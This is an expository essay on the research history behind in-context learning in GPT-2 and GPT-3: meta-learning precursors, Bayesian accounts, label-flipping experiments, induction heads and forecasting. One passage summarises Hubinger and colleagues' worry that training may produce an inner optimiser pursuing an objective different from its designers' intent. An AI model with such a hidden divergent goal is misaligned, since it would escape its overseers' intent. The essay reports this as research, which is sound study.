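SNAIL, a meta-learning model, takes a sequence of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one to classify, which is also the format of a few-shot prompt. *Learning from Few Examples* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that SNAIL can process the entire sequence in a single forward pass. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that SNAIL correctly classified 68% of photographs in a test with five classes and five labelled examples of each, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

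By 2017, researchers had built SNAIL, a network that used attention to learn from labelled examples in its input, in one forward pass and without changing its weights. GPT-2 differed from SNAIL mainly in training data and size. Of the earlier experiments, SNAIL gave the most direct reason to think that a Transformer could learn in context.

Meta-learning research did not point only in this direction, however. Another approach from 2017, Finn and colleagues' Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), does change the weights for each new task. Its outer loop looks for starting weights w from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough:

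new w = w − (step size) × (gradient of the loss on the new task's examples)

MAML learns a new task by gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This learning rule is built in and meta-learning supplies only the starting weights, so MAML is closer to fine-tuning than to in-context learning. OpenAI's plan to fine-tune GPT-2 would have fitted MAML well, because pre-training also supplies good starting weights. A reader of the meta-learning literature in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that large pre-trained models would need only brief fine-tuning, without expecting them to learn from prompts.

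### Why the training produces learning

The experiments with memory support the general prediction that a system with a memory, trained on many related tasks, will come to learn within each task. *Structure Learning in Motor Control* (2017) describes a recurrent network trained to model movement, rather than to choose actions, on problems with changing hidden conditions. It reports that "no special measures were required" to get the network to learn how to learn.

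Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this happens. They imagine a program that first picks a hidden task θ with probability P(θ), then produces a sequence x₁, x₂, … according to that task. A network has to predict each item from the ones before it. It never sees θ, and its loss is the same as a language model's. The lowest possible average loss belongs to the predictor

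p(xₜ | earlier items) = sum over θ of P(θ | earlier items) × p(xₜ | θ, earlier items)

The factor P(θ | earlier items) is the probability of each task given the items so far. It changes with every new item, so the best predictor has to keep revising its estimate of the task. A network that gets close to the lowest possible loss must do something equivalent, even though it isn't explicitly trained to estimate the task.

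Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. After n tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is

(number of heads + 1) / (n + 2)

The ideal predictor's estimate of the chance of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one head, and returns to 1/2 if the next toss is tails. The estimate depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave the predictor in the same state. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and mapped its internal states. The map closely resembled a diagram of the ideal predictor. Different orders of the same tosses led to roughly the same place, so the network had in effect learned to count heads and tails.

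The theory also gives an idea of how much evidence a predictor needs to identify a task. The ideal predictor's total extra loss from not knowing the task is at most log(1/P(θ)), however long the sequence. This limit is about 6.9 for a task that makes up one in a thousand training sequences, and about 13.8 for one in a million. The second task is a thousand times rarer, but the limit only doubles. This fits the finding that a handful of examples can be enough for GPT-3, although GPT-3 is not an ideal predictor and nobody knows the true P(θ) for tasks on the web.

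The argument applies only to tasks in the training distribution, so it supports task recognition more strongly than it supports learning a new rule. The researchers say that performance on combinations of input and state that never occurred in training depends on how well the network generalises. If the training text contained nothing like Brown and colleagues' symbol puzzles, the theory did not guarantee that GPT-3 could learn them.

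### A surprise, or basic theory?

Matthew Botvinick co-wrote the DeepMind paper on bandits. In a later interview, when he was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, he described the result as unplanned. His group had trained a recurrent network with one learning algorithm, and a second one had emerged on its own. This seemed to require only a system with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm to train it and a series of similar tasks.

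The published record suggests a narrower surprise, probably at getting a complete reinforcement learning procedure with its own way of exploring. Botvinick can hardly have been surprised that a network with fixed weights could learn at all. Six months before the bandit paper, he had co-written the paper with Santoro on the Omniglot experiment, in which the researchers shuffled the labels to make the network learn within an episode. Wang and colleagues also present their work as an extension of Hochreiter's method to reinforcement learning, though they could have noticed the effect first and found the precedent afterwards.

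In 2018, the DeepMind group suggested that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later experiment by Hattori and colleagues that supported this idea. Learning across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on the activity passing through those connections.

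Botvinick's account led to an argument in 2020 among people interested in AI safety. Some found it striking that a network could go on learning after its designers had frozen the weights, and took it as a sign that training could create new learning processes that nobody had asked for. A critic replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory and should not have surprised anyone. In a bandit problem, the best strategy has to depend on past rewards, because nothing else indicates which machine pays. Reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies, so the trained agent will use past rewards, just as an agent trained to play Pong will use the ball's position.

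The critic was right that the idea was old. Duan and colleagues trace their formulation to a 1960 paper by Feldbaum on control theory. Feldbaum treated the unknown features of a system as a hidden part of its state, which a controller has to estimate while it acts. He also noted that one could compute the best strategy in principle, but usually not in practice.

But training may not find the best strategy, even when researchers know what that strategy does. The OpenAI agent's results in the mazes varied greatly with the random starting weights. The LSTM in the Omniglot experiment could in principle have remembered five labels, yet it never got much above 63%. The experiments therefore showed which networks would succeed, which the researchers could not have predicted from theory alone.

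Another objection was that a network that played well might have learned only a crude rule, such as returning to whichever machine paid most recently. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on prediction and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They found that the trained agents behaved like ideal ones and had a similar computational structure, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence against a crude rule, at least on small tasks where researchers can calculate the ideal strategy. The paper appeared five months after the GPT-3 paper, so it could not have informed expectations of GPT-3.

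In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published in June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on its own objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one the model's designers intended. They described the two 2016 papers on reinforcement learning as the closest existing research had come to producing such a model.

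They therefore anticipated that training could create a second process of some importance inside a network. They did not predict that a language model would learn tasks from examples in its prompt. Such learning would not confirm their theory either, because a model, like the coin predictor, can revise its estimate of which task it faces without searching through plans or having an objective.

### From designed tasks to web text

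In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the set of tasks. Hochreiter and colleagues chose a family of functions, Santoro and colleagues shuffled labels, and Duan and colleagues generated bandits and mazes. To predict in-context learning in GPT-2 or GPT-3, a researcher also had to claim that ordinary web text already contains a suitable set of tasks.

One reason to doubt this was that labels in web text are not shuffled. The French for "bread" is "pain" on every page, so a model can store the translation in its weights and has less need to learn it from context. Other associations, such as which character in a story is the murderer, do change from one document to the next, so there is still some pressure to learn from context. But nobody could tell from the earlier experiments whether this pressure would be strong enough.

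Web text also lacks clear episodes. In most of their tests, Santoro and colleagues wiped the network's external memory before each new episode. When they stopped doing this, the network learned five-class problems much more slowly, though it still did well in some other conditions. A language model receives documents in which one task may run into another with no signal between them, so it must infer which earlier text is still relevant.

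None of the 2016 and 2017 meta-learning papers described here claims that natural text can replace a designed set of tasks. The clearest early statement of that idea is in the GPT-2 paper, where Radford and colleagues consider multitask training from a meta-learning perspective and use web text to supply the many tasks it requires.

The GPT-2 paper made this connection but did not fully work it out. Its meta-learning passage is about how many tasks a system needs for training, and does not cite the experiments with fixed weights as evidence that a model would learn from a series of examples in its context.

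In their May 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues compare few-shot prompting with the work of Hochreiter and of Vinyals. They write that all of it relies on a broad distribution of tasks, which for few-shot prompting is "implicit in the pre-training data". They credit the GPT-2 paper with the earlier attempt at this kind of meta-learning and cite no one before it. Someone may have suggested the same idea before 2019, since the literature on language models is large. But their co-author Pranav Shyam helped connect the project with meta-learning research, so they would probably have cited a well-known statement of the idea.

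Theorists came close to predicting in-context learning in May 2019, three months after GPT-2. A paper by Ortega and colleagues included a short section on "spontaneous meta-learning", which can occur when nobody has designed any tasks. They considered a predictor that reads an endless stream from a single source and has a limited number of memory states. The predictor must return to at least one of these states again and again. If we cut the stream at each return to that state, every piece begins with the predictor in the same state but the source in a possibly different one. Each piece is then like an episode with its own hidden task, so training on the stream amounts to meta-learning.

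They warned that "we cannot easily control *what* will be meta-learned" in this way, and that it could lead to undesirable emergent properties. This is a good general description of what happened with language models, but their examples involved coins and dice rather than text, and one cannot tell from their argument whether the resulting ability would be useful or negligible. Later in the same paper, they wrote that meta-learning "crucially relies on the skillful design of the class of tasks", so they still expected to need such design for good results, even though they knew that meta-learning could arise without it.

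### What the experiments showed about size

The meta-learning literature gave little indication of how large a language model would have to be to learn in context. Its networks were tiny compared with GPT-3. The coin experiment used 20 LSTM cells, the DeepMind bandit experiments used 48, and the OpenAI ones used 256 recurrent units. Researchers varied the tasks and the type of memory, but they did not measure how learning within a task improved as the same kind of network grew. Wang and colleagues explicitly left comparisons between architectures out of their paper.

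When a network performed poorly, the researchers mostly attributed this to something other than its size. After the OpenAI network did worse than the Gittins index on the hardest bandit problems, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the index's choices. It then did as well as the index, so the network was large enough and the problem was the reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained it. Santoro and colleagues attributed the LSTM's weakness to its unstructured memory, and Mishra and colleagues replaced recurrence with attention.

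Ortega and colleagues listed the network's memory capacity as one factor in whether training gets close to the ideal predictor. They called their assumption that training reaches it "very strong". They also noted that, in the worst case, the number of different responses a network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This suggests that bigger models might do better on a set of tasks as varied as those on the web, but it does not predict the size at which GPT-2's poor translations would become good.

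Brown and colleagues could not have found that number in the earlier research either. They judged from GPT-2's scores that meta-learning "clearly requires substantial improvement" before it can be practical. Their hope that a larger model would provide that improvement came from trends in language models, not from meta-learning experiments.

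## Later laboratory studies: what the examples do and where the ability comes from

When Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper, they did not know what the model was doing with the examples in a prompt. They wrote in its discussion of limitations that few-shot learning might teach the model new tasks "from scratch" or might only help it recognise tasks it had learned in training. They described a spectrum between the two. At one end, the training text already contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of question. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They thought that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pre-training, and that word puzzles and tasks with invented words were the most likely to involve new learning.

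Whether the examples bring out existing skills or teach new ones affects how predictable the ability was. Anyone who knew that the web is full of translations and quizzes could expect a model trained on it to pick up those skills, and a prompt that displays the task to bring them out. New learning is harder to foresee, because the training text would have to give the model a general procedure for finding rules, and no one could tell from a list of the text's topics whether it had.

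### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put the recognition account into mathematical form. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. For example, a short biography usually gives a name first, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such a document better if it infers the concept from the text so far, so pre-training favours weights that can do this. The same inference works on a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The examples show that a nationality follows each name, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

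The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Ortega and colleagues used the same kind of average in 2019 for tasks that researchers design, and Xie and colleagues later applied it to prompts and ordinary pre-training.

A few demonstrations can be enough to identify the right task. Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each demonstration is four times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 4 each time. After three demonstrations they are 64 to 99, or about 39%. After four they are 256 to 99, or 72%, and after five they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. The model's answers could therefore go from mostly wrong to mostly right after five demonstrations without the model learning anything new about how to do the task.

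Real prompts pose a problem for this account because they don't resemble real documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. If the joins cut the evidence per example from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, five examples raise the probability only to 24%. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, predictions still become as good as possible if the information in each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they carry more information per join.

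The researchers tested the idea on artificial text from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. Small Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. Models trained on random sequences containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens did not learn in context either. The models also could not learn concepts from prompts if those concepts were absent from the training text, so in this setting in-context learning was only the recognition of concepts already seen in training.

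With 64 examples and the smallest vocabulary, accuracy also rose with model size, from 60.2% for a Transformer with 4 layers to 81.2% for one with 12 and 84.7% for one with 16. The two larger models had the same loss, so Xie and colleagues suggest that size can improve in-context learning without lowering the loss. That would matter for GPT-3, because its loss was the only thing OpenAI had forecast precisely. But the margins of error for the two models overlap, and the difference between them vanished with the largest vocabulary. An LSTM with a quarter as many parameters as the 16-layer Transformer reached 95.8%, perhaps because LSTMs resemble the process that generated the text.

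Researchers disagree about whether real language models are strictly Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor cannot expect its own estimate to rise or fall, because it would already have adjusted the estimate to match. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break this rule on data whose order does not matter, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that the way models adapt to reversed or meaningless labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. The theory of Xie and colleagues assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, which no real model does. It is more convincing as an explanation of why coherent documents would encourage task recognition than as an exact description of what GPT-3 computes.

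### A better instruction in place of the examples

If demonstrations only identify a task, a good enough instruction should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation, using versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. Their simplest prompt was "French:" followed by the sentence, then "English:". The table compares its BLEU scores with those of their reproduction of OpenAI's format on a model called Curie.

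| Prompt format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

In OpenAI's format, ten examples added 9 points. In the format with colons, they added almost nothing, and that format without examples beat OpenAI's with ten. A single example lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the output and found that the model treated the example as part of a continuous story, so the example's meaning carried over into the translation. They concluded that demonstrations often help with "task location", which means finding a skill the model already has, and that OpenAI had underestimated how well GPT-3 could do without examples.

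Reynolds and McDonell chose this single task because their budget was small, and translation is the task where recognition was always most plausible. Their reproduction also fell well short of the published scores. OpenAI had reported 31.4 with one example and 38.3 with 64 for its 13-billion-parameter model, which Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. Later researchers put Curie at 6.7 billion parameters, but OpenAI's published score for that size with 64 examples, 36.4, is still higher than any the colon prompt achieved. So a change of wording can match the effect of ten examples, but the results do not show that it can match the effect of 64.

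### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the examples in the prompt but replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. In a prompt for judging film reviews, for instance, a positive review might be labelled negative. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

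Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no examples. When there are only two labels to choose from, about half of random labels are correct, so the researchers also tried labels that were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J's score fell by almost 10 points.

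Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. The models evidently used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. The link between each input and its answer hardly mattered.

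Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but did if it includes adapting to a format and a set of possible answers. They warned that in-context learning might fail on any task whose answers the model could not already work out.

The results don't extend to GPT-3 as well as the average suggests. Because of cost, the researchers tested it on only six datasets, and most of the other models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Results also varied by dataset. On one set of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels could hardly have worked for GPT-3's word puzzles, because the answer could be any English word.

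### Reversed labels and larger models

Reversing the labels in the examples makes the prompt conflict with what the model learned in training. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", with 16 examples of each. They then asked the model to label a new review and scored its answer against the true label. A model that is normally right 80% of the time would still score 80% if the examples had no effect, and 20% if it followed the reversed labels perfectly.

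With reversed examples, small models kept roughly their usual accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later model than GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the examples against the ordinary meaning of the words. One of Google's PaLM models fell to 31%. The original GPT-3 was in between. Even its largest version dropped only to chance, so the reversed examples could cancel its prior knowledge but not make it follow them.

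In a second test, Lu and colleagues used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but did well with 540 billion.

Lu and colleagues attribute these changes to model size. The PaLM results are good evidence for this, since the three models had the same training data and procedure. The OpenAI results are weaker evidence, because the company had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and had trained it further after pre-training.

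Reversing the labels is also a strict test of whether a model learns from its examples as an ordinary classifier would. A classifier trained from scratch learns equally well with swapped labels, because "positive" is just an arbitrary name to it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared normal and reversed labels across several model families, over 100 runs each, and found that models usually did significantly worse with the reversed ones. The models use the labels in the examples, but what they learned in pre-training still influences their answers.

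### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure the two abilities separately. They define recognition as using the example inputs and the example labels without using how they are paired:

p(answer | question, pairs) = p(answer | question, inputs, labels)

Under this definition, shuffling the labels among the inputs changes nothing. The researchers tested models on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. "Gold" prompts had correct labels and allowed both recognition and learning. "Random" prompts had random labels, which left only recognition. "Abstract" prompts replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed every hint of what the task was, which left only learning. Because even "0" is associated with "negative" in ordinary text, the researchers randomly reassigned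 the symbols for each prompt. Santoro and colleagues had shuffled their labels for the same reason in 2016.

With random labels, GPT-3's smallest version, which has 350 million parameters, already scored about 10 points above guessing when given eight examples, and neither a larger model nor more examples raised this much. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the full GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model called OPT did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Meta's LLaMA, at 65 billion parameters, also improved steadily with abstract labels but still scored lower than it did with correct ones.

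These results explain much of the disagreement. Min and colleagues had worked mostly with models and prompts for which performance comes almost entirely from recognition. Correct labels matter more as models get larger and prompts include more examples. One conflict remains, because Lu and colleagues group the full GPT-3 with the small models even for meaningless labels, whereas Pan and colleagues found that it handled them well. The two groups used different tasks and prompts. Pan and colleagues found that abstract labels worked much better for judging sentiment than for judging whether one sentence implies another, so the choice of tasks could explain the difference.

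The split helps show what anyone could have predicted. Recognition was present in small models, and the GPT-2 paper had more or less described it. Learning a new pairing from the prompt was the part that grew between small models and GPT-3. But Pan and colleagues caution that a large model may handle abstract labels by matching the pattern to a concept from pre-training, such as "sort these into two groups by tone", and they accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

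The two abilities may interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both through pre-training and found that they competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning overall. The researchers also combined two small models adaptively, and together these beat a model more than twice as large.

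### The induction head

Experiments with prompts treat the model as a closed box. Olsson and colleagues looked inside for the mechanism, and proposed a circuit called the induction head. A Transformer's layers contain many attention heads, each of which decides which earlier tokens to take information from. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works as follows:

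1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an early layer copies in information about the token just before it. That position now carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries a trace of "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because, as Muşat and colleagues point out, "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until the first head has acted. The circuit works on any pair of tokens, whether or not they occurred together in training. To identify such heads, Olsson and colleagues fed their models a repeated sequence of random tokens and looked for heads that found the earlier match and made the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

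Literal copying cannot complete "bread →", because "bread" has not appeared before. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models have heads that copy more loosely, matching similar tokens and predicting something similar to what followed them. Such a head could match "bread" with "sea" and "cheese" and make a French noun more likely. The researchers propose that heads like this account for most in-context learning in large models, but they call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

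They measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text at successive points in training. The difference was under 0.15 at first, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for a large model, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never made the jump.

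To test whether the heads caused the jump, the researchers changed the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it. One-layer models then did make the jump, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the improvement with context. For their largest models, the researchers had no removal tests and only 15 snapshots from training. They acknowledged that something else, such as a new ability to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the jump.

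According to *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), the change is sudden because the two parts of the circuit depend on each other. A head that copies the previous token does nothing for in-context learning until another head can look up the copy, and the second head has nothing to look up without the first. Neither head lowers the loss alone, so training does little to strengthen either until both begin to form.

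Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and six others who wrote the GPT-3 paper had predicted that GPT-3 would be better at in-context learning. Two years later they were at Anthropic, still working out how the ability arose, and they helped write the paper on induction heads. The paper describes an abrupt change that "seems surprising", since one would expect in-context learning to improve gradually with training and with size.

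The jump was about equally large in models of many sizes, whereas few-shot scores rose steeply with model size. The mere presence of induction heads therefore does not explain the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-2 on the word puzzles. Later work found a second kind of head that matters for in-context learning, the function vector head, whose output carries a compact code for the task in the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared both kinds in 12 language models and found that they are distinct mechanisms but correlated, so it is risky to credit induction heads with an ability just because the two appear together.

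### Text that produces the ability

The early meta-learning experiments had left open whether training on ordinary text is enough to make a model learn from its context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the training data to find out which of its properties lead to in-context learning (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). In-context learning appeared when the data were "bursty", meaning that an item turns up several times close together and then not for a long while. It also needed a large number of rare items, and it was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one place to another.

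Natural language has all of these properties. A minor character's surname may occur thirty times in one story and nowhere else in the training text. Storing it in the weights is hardly worthwhile, but tracking it through the story lowers the loss on many predictions. Common words with fixed meanings are better stored in the weights. Chan and colleagues found that the two ways of learning could coexist in one model if a few items were very common and most were rare, as is the case with words.

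They also found that such data produced in-context learning in Transformers but not in recurrent networks. This fits OpenAI's measurements, in which Transformers used distant text well, but it conflicts with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose LSTMs did better than Transformers. The findings probably differ because the two groups made different data, and neither result shows which architecture would do better with web text.

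The examples in a few-shot prompt all follow the same template, which is a more specific pattern than repeated names. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for this pattern in real text, where it occurs whenever two phrases in a passage have a similar structure. When they disrupted these parallel structures in the training data, in-context learning dropped significantly. The parallel structures mattered more than repeated runs of words or dependencies between distant parts of a text.

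OpenAI selected its training text for long-range structure and quality, not for parallel phrases. If Chen and colleagues are right, those phrases, found in lists, tables and repetitive prose, were the most useful part of the text for in-context learning. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and most of their test tasks were simple because such models fail at harder ones. They did not train models from scratch, so their experiments cannot show how the ability first forms.

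### Losing the ability with more training

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning often fades as training continues. They made artificial data in which a model could get the right answer either from the examples in its context or from memory. In-context learning appeared first, but with further training the models relied on memory instead, while the loss kept falling. The same thing happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

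This weakens any argument that lower loss must bring better in-context learning. In-context learning in the broad sense is closely connected to loss, as Riechers and colleagues showed, because context reduces uncertainty. But when a model can get the same answer from memory, training may eventually lead it to rely on memory instead. Singh and colleagues worked only with artificial data, however, and much of what web documents contain is too rare to memorise, so a language model trained on them continues to benefit from using context. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on few tokens for its size, to save computation. It is not known whether a much longer run would have weakened its few-shot learning, and nothing in OpenAI's published reasons suggests that anyone had considered the possibility.

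### Does it count as learning?

Some theorists defend the word "learning" by comparing the forward pass with ordinary training. Several papers from 2022 and 2023 proposed that a Transformer can carry out something like gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made a related argument about the layers of a standard Transformer. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network with its own weights, W. Let a be what the attention layer passes on for the final token alone, and let a + d be what it passes on when the examples are present. The next step multiplies this by W, and simple algebra gives

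W(a + d) = (W + U)a, where U = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

The left side is the real computation, with the context and the original weights. The right side omits the context and adds a correction U to the weights. The two sides are equal, so the block behaves as if the examples had adjusted its weights. The correction is low-rank, meaning it changes the weights in a very restricted way. Dherin and colleagues argue that this may help explain how models use a prompt to learn patterns that were not in their training data.

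The equation is exact, but it holds for any context, even a useless one. It shows that reading a prompt can have the same effect as changing the weights, but not whether that change amounts to learning a task or retrieving one. The actual weights do not change, and the correction disappears when the prompt is removed.

Recent descriptions of in-context learning still differ on whether models learn new tasks from the examples or use the examples to draw on what they already know. *Unlocking In-Context Learning* describes it as solving tasks that were not seen in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the examples as activating the right part of the knowledge in a model's parameters. It adds that the ability originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters and that this threshold has been falling as methods improve. The threshold is hard to reconcile with earlier results,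 because GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed tasks from example pairs, and Pan and colleagues found recognition at 350 million. A figure near 100 billion makes more sense for learning unfamiliar pairings, though even that depends on the task. The experiments support the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described in 2020, with recognition producing most of the gains on familiar tasks and large models doing some real learning of new pairings.

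### Training for it on purpose

GPT-2 and GPT-3 acquired in-context learning from web text, but researchers could train later models for it directly. MetaICL, a model from 2021, was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained further on a large collection of labelled datasets arranged as few-shot prompts. Its explicit training objective was to predict the last answer in each prompt from the earlier examples.

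Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered MetaICL's scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than they lowered those of ordinary language models, even though MetaICL had been trained for in-context learning. Under one method of scoring, it kept 95% of the benefit of examples on classification tasks even when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels. The training had made the model better at using the format of a prompt, while leaving it to make almost no use of what the examples taught. Min and colleagues suspect that the format is easier to exploit than the pairing of inputs and labels, so the model learns to use the format first during the extra training.

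Developers increasingly used instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a pre-trained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, sometimes with solved examples included. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With meaningless labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned one by 9.6 points and almost matched an untuned model nearly eight times its size. With reversed labels, untuned PaLM's accuracy fell below the level of guessing, a sign that it was following the examples, while the tuned models' accuracy never did. Tuning improved the models' learning from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

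GPT-3's context window had room for about 100 short examples. Later models have room for hundreds or thousands, and using that many is called many-shot prompting. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples when models mainly had to recognise a task. Pan and colleagues found that large models were still improving at 32 examples when they had to learn an unfamiliar set of labels, so longer prompts should help most with that kind of learning.

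## Hindsight: could the ability have been forecast from smaller models?

The laboratory studies explain in-context learning after the fact. To forecast it before GPT-3, someone would have had to notice it in a smaller model, measure how it changed with size, and extend the trend. GPT-2 gave people outside OpenAI their first chance to do this.

### Outside observers in 2019 and 2020

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published two essays on GPT-2 in February 2019. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he argued that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, GPT-2 had written a battle scene that included Aragorn and Gandalf, whom the prompt did not mention. Alexander compared the muddled story to a dream, in which the brain keeps making predictions with no sense data to correct them.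 The next day he replied to a machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher". He said that people also blend their experience into a slurry, only more finely (released as audio by the SSC Podcast, 2019).

Alexander thus expected prediction to bring some understanding, but his essay on dreams does not discuss solved examples in a prompt. Two commenters came a little closer to that idea. One pointed out that the words "For today's homework assignment" had led GPT-2 to write like a school student. Another, who claimed to work in the field, agreed that a prompt without those words would have produced a different style. Both saw that a prompt controls more than the subject of the text, but neither suggested using one to teach a task.

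Gwern Branwen, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry, wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after GPT-3 appeared and has revised it since. He says that the gains from size continued as OpenAI had forecast, but he calls GPT-3's meta-learning "unpredicted" and says that nobody had designed GPT for it "in any way". He knows of no one who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen where it did.

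He had not expected the gains in loss to continue so well, either. He had guessed that GPT-3 would have closer to 100 billion parameters. He had also come to believe, from the results of other companies' large models, that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. He believed this even though he knew OpenAI's scaling papers. His account, like Tom Brown's 60%, is a recollection from after the event.

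Branwen's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, is misleading because it mixes units. The first number is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25%. Even this figure compares losses on different test texts. The correction makes forecasting look harder, because the same change in ability came with a much smaller change in loss.

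Branwen also writes that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without a blog post, and that he found "remarkably little interest from researchers". The public began to notice once OpenAI let some people try the model. He thinks the standard tests were partly to blame, because a reader would never guess from GPT-3's LAMBADA score how flexible the model was. He writes that the few-shot results might have revealed this flexibility, "but only if you already thought meta-learning was important".

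Branwen is scornful of the researchers he describes, so his account of their reaction is not neutral. His evidence about what other laboratories built is stronger. Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware to build a model like GPT-3, yet three months after the GPT-3 paper he knew of no new model of the same type with even 17 billion parameters. A laboratory that had foreseen what GPT-3 could do from a prompt would probably have wanted its own, although Google and DeepMind may have thought it a poor use of money.

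### GPT-2 with more examples

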